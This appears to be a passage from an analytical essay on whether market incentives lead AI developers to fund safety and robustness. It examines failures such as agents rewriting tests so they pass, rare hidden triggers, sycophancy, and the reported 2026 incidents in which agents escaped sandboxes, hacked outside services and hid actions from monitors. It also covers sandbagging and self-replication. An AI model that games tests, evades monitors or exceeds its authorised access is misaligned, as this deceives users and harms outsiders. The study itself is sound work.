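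Direct regulation doesn't depend on what a company can pay. A rule requiring every developer to run a weapons filter would bind even a company whose customers never asked for one. Regulation also works without an exact failure rate, so it suits dangers that people can describe before any case has occurred. Shavell cautions that such rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that they don't make a company that follows them pay for the harm it still causes. Friedman adds that regulators move slowly. For instance, a rule that covers only models above a certain size becomes obsolete when smaller models gain the same abilities.

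### Failures that look like success

Some failures happen often enough to be seen, but nobody recognises them. In his 2018 argument about worst-case performance, Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, perhaps by behaving erratically or doing what an attacker wants. In a malign failure, the system keeps behaving competently, but toward a goal that nobody intended.

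A benign failure can still be disastrous if the stakes are high, but it usually looks like a failure. A customer who receives nonsense complains. But suppose a customer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent quietly rewrites the tests. The customer sees a finished job and renews the subscription. Commercial pressure then favours the agent that cheats over one that reports it could not do the work, at least until the program breaks. Even then, the customer may blame somebody else.

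Christiano admitted that the line between benign and malign failures can blur. If a powerful system searches for the plan that best satisfies its prediction of what people want, even a small error in the prediction could lead it to work against them. He thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible. He was more hopeful about malign failures, partly because they involve competent behaviour, which training builds only from machinery that helps the system during training. That machinery should therefore also be active on ordinary training data, where researchers might find it by inspecting the network. A benign failure on an unfamiliar input may leave no such trace. Christiano presented this as a hope, and it depends on methods for reading a network's internal workings that did not exist when he wrote.

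Ziegler's hypothetical model with hidden aims would also go unrecognised, because it misbehaves too seldom for training to reveal it. Let $r$ be the chance of misbehaviour per use, $T$ the number of uses in training and $N$ the number in deployment. The chance that the model gets through training without misbehaving and then misbehaves at least once in deployment is

$$e^{-rT}\left(1-e^{-rN}\right).$$

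If a model misbehaves on average once in ten billion uses, it has a 99% chance of getting through 100 million uses in training without misbehaving. At 2.5 billion uses a day after deployment, it has a 99.9% chance of misbehaving within a month. Retraining on observed failures cannot prevent this if none occurred during training.

In the interview with Filan, Ziegler linked this strategy to the failure rate his team measured on ordinary stories. The model could also wait for a clear sign that it was in real use, and the team's deliberate attacks on the filter were a rough test for that. Filan suggested a third strategy, in which the model steers the world into a situation that training never covered and misbehaves there. Ziegler replied that the steering would itself be unacceptable behaviour, so oversight should catch it then.

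How often a hidden trigger comes up depends heavily on whether anyone is looking for it. The Redwood paper describes a model that misbehaves whenever SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, turns its input into a number with 80 leading zeros in binary. The paper suggests this could happen in a large deployment, but at 2.5 billion random queries a day, the average wait would be more than a trillion years. Someone would have to search for such inputs, which is roughly what Bitcoin miners do.

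These are possibilities, and Ziegler did not claim to have seen a model behave this way. If one did, the developer would have trouble recognizing the problem even after the first incident. A single strange action among tens of billions would look like a glitch, and repeating the query would almost certainly produce a normal answer. A company that ranks failures by how many complaints they cause would put this one near the bottom.

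### Failures that users like

Users can also reward a failure. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users also tend to prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

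Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on live users, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. The company gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and launched the model.

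Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. Users' ratings had conflicted with OpenAI's stated goal, and the ratings had too much influence during training.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Commercial pressure may well have helped, since user feedback was one of the signals OpenAI was watching. But this version was so sycophantic that people noticed. If a milder version had raised the ratings a little without annoying anyone, OpenAI might have kept it.

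Sycophancy was common in the update, but the worst harm from it could be rare. Suppose, using invented proportions, that one user in 1,000 is in a fragile state and acts on bad advice that the model has endorsed, while the other 999 enjoy the flattery or ignore it. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, ten would come to harm, some of those ten would press the thumbs-up button, and the average rating would rise. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. At the same rate, 500,000 of them would come to harm.

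In the earlier cost model, the developer gains a little from nearly everyone and loses a lot on a few, and it sees the gains immediately while any lawsuits arrive years later. OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates early. A direct test for sycophancy could also catch the milder version, so this was a better remedy than waiting for complaints, though it covers only the behaviour that OpenAI now knows to look for.

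### What developers did in 2026

Developers took much more drastic action in 2026, after AI agents attacked real companies. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July, it shut down the service that ran the agents' code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

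OpenAI also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which ones could resume. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

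These steps came after the agents had harmed outsiders, but one reason for them was a future risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided this before the release, under a policy it had already published.

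The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident doesn't seem to have been rare in the conditions that produced it. OpenAI built a test, based partly on the incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the public product's safeguards. A failure that common can be found without statistics if someone thinks to run the relevant test, but OpenAI built this one after the attack.

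Astra scored 0% on the same test, and at the launch OpenAI cited this as a reason to delegate tasks to it with more confidence. The progress was fragile. In late September, Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that, after internal tests, OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of its next attempt, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

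Here OpenAI acted before the public could use the model, but its motive is less clear. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its instructions and report honestly, so both faults would make the product worse as well as more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard for business customers. OpenAI could have been protecting sales, outsiders or both, and its statement is consistent with all three. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after a delay of less than two months, and claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost.

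In the meantime, OpenAI had stopped training again after finding, on 20 September, that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company says it contained the incident. It paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October with the live internet cut off. Models in training now work with stored copies of web pages. OpenAI called this "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

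During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That statement does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

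Routine commercial loss, meaning the steady cost of many small failures, does not explain the two training pauses. OpenAI did not mention customers leaving or claims accumulating in any of its accounts. It described the summer pause as acting on its commitment to slow or stop development when the risk is unacceptable. The company had other reasons to be careful in public, since it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. A loss of trust then could cost far more than any refund. But that kind of pressure comes from a conspicuous event. The attack on Hugging Face met all three conditions because it was visible, its source was identifiable, and it threatened OpenAI's business.

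Competition can also lead companies to weaken their safety commitments, as Anthropic's policy shows. In February 2026, the company removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had not suffered a loss that forced it to drop the pledge. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, while the benefit of its caution goes mostly to other people. Friedman describes the same problem, in which every company might prefer a slower race but none can risk slowing down first.

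Bloomberg reported that by November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that test versions of their models had accessed other organisations' systems, and both had said that it would make sense to pace development. These statements are weaker than the old pledge because they leave each company free to decide when to do so. OpenAI's pauses show that a company may stop without a binding promise, at least for a few weeks and after something has gone wrong.

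Much of the record came to light only because the July attack led people to look. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the attack and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of these incidents never became news on their own. Some may have done no damage, and an organisation that doesn't know an agent has been in its systems cannot complain or sue.

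On 22 October, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI's tests also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let an attacker run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February but did not publish a new version at the time. Nobody knew yet that the mistake was a security problem, so users kept running the faulty version for months.

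## If developers pay for robustness, what is left for outside safety researchers?

Brotli's developers fixed their code in February, but users stayed exposed because nobody shipped the fix. A published defence against an AI failure likewise protects no users until a developer adopts it, and it makes no difference if the developer would have built the same defence at the same time anyway.

Let $a$ be the chance that a developer adopts a published defence. Let $f$ be the chance that a developer willing to adopt it would have built an equivalent on its own just as soon. The chance that the outside work changes the product is then

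$$a(1-f).$$

The table uses invented numbers.

| Developer's demand for the defence | $a$ | $f$ | Chance that outside work changes the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Moderate | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

Outside researchers achieve most by working on defences that developers would install but would not invent themselves. Developers would not adopt most published work in the top row unless a law or a safety policy forced them to, even though the claim of neglect implies that the best opportunities are there.

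Whether safety work also advances capabilities is a separate question from whether it is neglected, although the claim of neglect addresses both. A defence that customers want will spread quickly and help sell the product. But if the developer was about to build it anyway, the outside version hardly speeds up the product, so such research is more likely to be wasted than harmful. The hard case is a defence that developers badly want but cannot build, such as a complete solution to prompt injection. An outsider who found one would make agents much safer, and companies would then give those agents far more work.

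Even research aimed at preventing catastrophes can have buyers. Redwood wanted very high reliability for powerful future systems, but a hospital could use it today and would pay for it. Suppose a program reads 60% of scans itself, passes the rest to a doctor, and makes at most one mistake per 10,000 scans it reads. Out of a million scans, doctors would have to read only 400,000, and the program would get at most 60 wrong.

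### Is robustness still neglected?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from FAR.AI, argued that robustness would probably keep lagging behind average performance. Its best evidence was that the Go program KataGo remained vulnerable to attack even when it was made stronger. KataGo is already strongly superhuman when it examines 2,048 positions per move, yet one attack still won 76% of games against it when it examined ten million. FAR.AI's researchers made subjective guesses of a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

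They worried mainly about training, and less about customers' products. Most plans for aligning a powerful system use helper models to score its answers or check it for hidden faults. A system trained to get high scores may learn to fool the helper instead of doing the job well. Reward models, the helpers that score a language model's text during training, have given high scores to gibberish.

A lag does not prove neglect, though. In the essay, FAR.AI called adversarial robustness "relatively crowded", and a crowded field can make slow progress because the problem is hard. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about fault-tolerant alignment, which it called highly neglected. This means designing training to work even when a helper has been fooled. One proposal is to periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest helper. The helper then has to avoid being fooled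 repeatedly by the same trick, which is easier than never being fooled at all.

FAR.AI's later work suggests that weak safeguards result more from underspending than from technical difficulty. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models used pieces from public forums and code repositories that anybody could find in about fifteen minutes. The minimum standard FAR.AI published alongside the ranking consists entirely of defences that some developers already run. Another paper on filters would therefore do little for xAI's or Google's users, because the filters already exist and the companies lack a reason to install them.

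The opposite view is that companies now spend so much on robustness that it is no longer neglected. The best evidence for this is in *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). His team ran the tests in which the institute found a 40-fold rise in the time needed to jailbreak models. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in extra filters and training, although he recalls that people once expected smarter models simply to understand the situation and refuse.

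But that investment has been narrow. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, and about ten minutes to get it to help with other kinds of harm. Recent models from different developers took between half an hour and five hours. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users, so developers' motives don't fully explain the narrow focus.

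I think whether robustness is neglected or crowded depends on the failure and the developer. Biological jailbreaks are a crowded problem at Anthropic, while xAI was not using the known defences against cyber jailbreaks. Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download one and easily remove its refusals, and the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls. The institute reports limited progress on this problem, even in academic research. One early result suggests that leaving harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones. It is unclear how well this works in practice, so outside researchers still have a lot to find out.

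### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. The team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had urged researchers to measure this. The title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They first needed one capability score per model. They took 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, put the results in a matrix $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, $PC_1$, the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. The capability score of model $i$ is

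$$(B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

The capability score, a single number, captured 70.8% of the variation in test results across 26 chat models. For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety and capability scores, which compares the two rankings and runs from −100% for opposite orders to 100% for identical ones. On every benchmark, a higher safety score means safer behaviour.

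| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
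| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by that standard TruthfulQA was effectively another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They advised safety researchers to leave the problems those benchmarks measure to general AI progress and work on ones that larger models will still have.

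Whether robustness rose with ordinary accuracy depended on the kind of robustness. Among image classifiers, ordinary accuracy had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on naturally confusing photographs, but a −41.8% correlation with resistance to images an attacker had deliberately altered. More capable models handle naturally occurring hard cases better, but this does not seem to protect them from an attacker.

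The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. The Brier score, a common measure of a model's confidence, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $A(c)$ is the share of right answers among those given with confidence $c$, the score splits into two parts:

$$E\left[(A(c)-c)^2\right] + E\left[A(c)(1-A(c))\right].$$

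A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. The calibration part of the Brier score is therefore zero for both. The other part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one. Lower is better, so the stronger model gets a better Brier score only because it is more accurate. In the experiments, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while the square root of the calibration part alone correlated at 20.1%. Some work on hallucination can therefore improve honesty about uncertainty without adding knowledge.

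These correlations show how much safer more capable models tend to look. They do not directly measure spillover, which is how much more capable a model becomes when somebody works on its safety. The two can differ even for factual accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was more reliable than o4-mini because it declined more questions, while showing no gain in knowledge.

### Later tests of the same idea

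The jailbreak correlations are also less certain than they look. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation stronger than 39%, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Two of the three jailbreak correlations are weaker than that.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41, so the negative relationship from 2024 did not reappear. The difference between +0.08 and +0.34 could be due to chance.

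Wang and colleagues give a good warning about small samples. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, got the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly called 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the tasks.

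Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had found much the same for one version of BBQ, which had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a model can appear less biased because it is more capable.

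For small models, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise finds that the link between capability and safety depends heavily on how each test is built. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose risky actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. The 2024 warning about mislabelled benchmarks has held up well, but the individual percentages are much less reliable. None of these studies measures how applying a particular safety method changes a model's capabilities.

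### Smarter models or easier sales?

Work on factual accuracy is the most likely to raise general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika warned. Developers already want it, so an outsider who makes models more knowledgeable adds little safety that developers wouldn't have added themselves. Teaching a model to admit ignorance is a better target, since popular benchmarks award no points for it.

Making a model resistant to jailbreaks does little to improve its general ability. A separate filter leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, adds to the running cost and blocks some harmless requests. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it does in image classifiers. But if a developer's safety policy forbids releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards, the developer can sell that model sooner when somebody publishes a better filter.

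Capability explains little of the variation in resistance to prompt injection either. In a public competition to hijack agents, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models ($R^2 = 0.097$, a correlation of about 0.31). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which appears to use data from the same competition, notes that GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest, in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the paper attributes the differences more to the model's family and training than to capability.

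Commercially, though, prompt injection may matter most of the three, because a company that trusts an agent with its inbox can give it many more tasks. Suppose a defence cuts the failure rate per task from $p$ to $p'$, and customers respond by raising the number of tasks from $N$ to $N'$. The number of failures changes by a factor of

$$\frac{N'}{N}\cdot\frac{p'}{p}.$$

If the defence makes failures ten times rarer but customers delegate twenty times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles. Customers also get twenty times as much work done. That may justify the extra failures if the stakes are low, but it doesn't if a single failure could be catastrophic and the extra work is worth little by comparison.

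One argument that Ren and colleagues list against robustness research is that self-driving cars are rare because they are not robust enough, so making them robust would advance general capabilities. This confuses wider deployment with greater capability. A car that ignores a misleading sticker on a road sign has not become more intelligent, but its maker can sell it in more cities. Anyone worried about the pace of AI deployment should count those extra sales as spillover, even if every capability benchmark stays flat.

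In its essay, FAR.AI expected its research directions to have limited spillover. It also warned that the easiest way to make a model more robust may be to make it more capable, and advised researchers to focus on the gap between average and worst-case performance. Fault-tolerant alignment carries its own risk, which the essay did not discuss at length. If a developer's training system stops rewarding gibberish, the developer gets a better model as well as a safer one.

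### Work that developers have less reason to buy

A developer can test its own safeguards, but customers have little reason to trust its comparison with a rival's. FAR.AI's leaderboard provides an outside comparison by running the same attacks on four companies' models under the same conditions. Developers had usually compared a new model with their own previous one, which shows whether the new model is better but not whether it is secure. If a public body required FAR.AI's minimum standard, or a similar one, when buying AI services, a lagging developer would have a commercial reason to install defences that its ordinary customers never asked for.

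Ranking models by how easy they are to break also shows attackers which one to target, and a developer can train against a published test without making its model safer in general. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret, which limits both problems a little.

Developers cooperate with outside testers when the results help them fix a product. Davies's team reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to OpenAI, and flaws in Constitutional Classifiers to Anthropic, and worked with both companies on repairs. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. Public comparisons of developers are harder to get through this kind of cooperation. AISI deliberately avoids comparing named developers in its trends report, and it labels the models only with letters in its chart of the 40-fold improvement in safeguards.

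Outsiders can also check the tests themselves. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that calls every record unsafe has a recall of 1. Its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \pi \cdot 1}{\pi + 1}.$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, this is 0.690. Wang and colleagues, who list themselves as independent researchers, found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this useless program. A developer whose model has a good F1 score has no incentive to point out that a useless program can outscore real models.

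Companies also rarely have reason to publish data on their models' failures. Desai and colleagues released each model's answers and scores for individual questions, so anyone can see what went wrong instead of relying on a percentage. The release covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 questions per benchmark, so it could contain nearly three million scored answers. Other researchers can use them to check a benchmark without paying to run every model again.

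The collection is much less useful for studying rare failures, because 1,000 questions per benchmark are far too few to reveal them. Finding one-in-a-million failures requires production traffic, which only developers have. Outside researchers could contribute a great deal by studying that traffic, but only if developers or regulators gave them access in a form that protects users' privacy.

Work on failures that no customer would report has the weakest commercial backing. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests whether models could copy themselves to other computers, with tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing time. On 11 of these tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at early steps such as obtaining money, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The tasks are simplified,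 and the institute had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted.

It also studies sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A customer would never notice if a model hid its ability to design weapons. The developer has some reason to care, since its safety policy relies on the test results, but a model that appears harmless is also easier to release. In the institute's experiments, models could sandbag when told to. For small models, a probe that reads the network's internal activity worked on both easy and hard tasks, while a monitor that reads only the model's text became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task with tools. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor can confuse those with deliberate ones.
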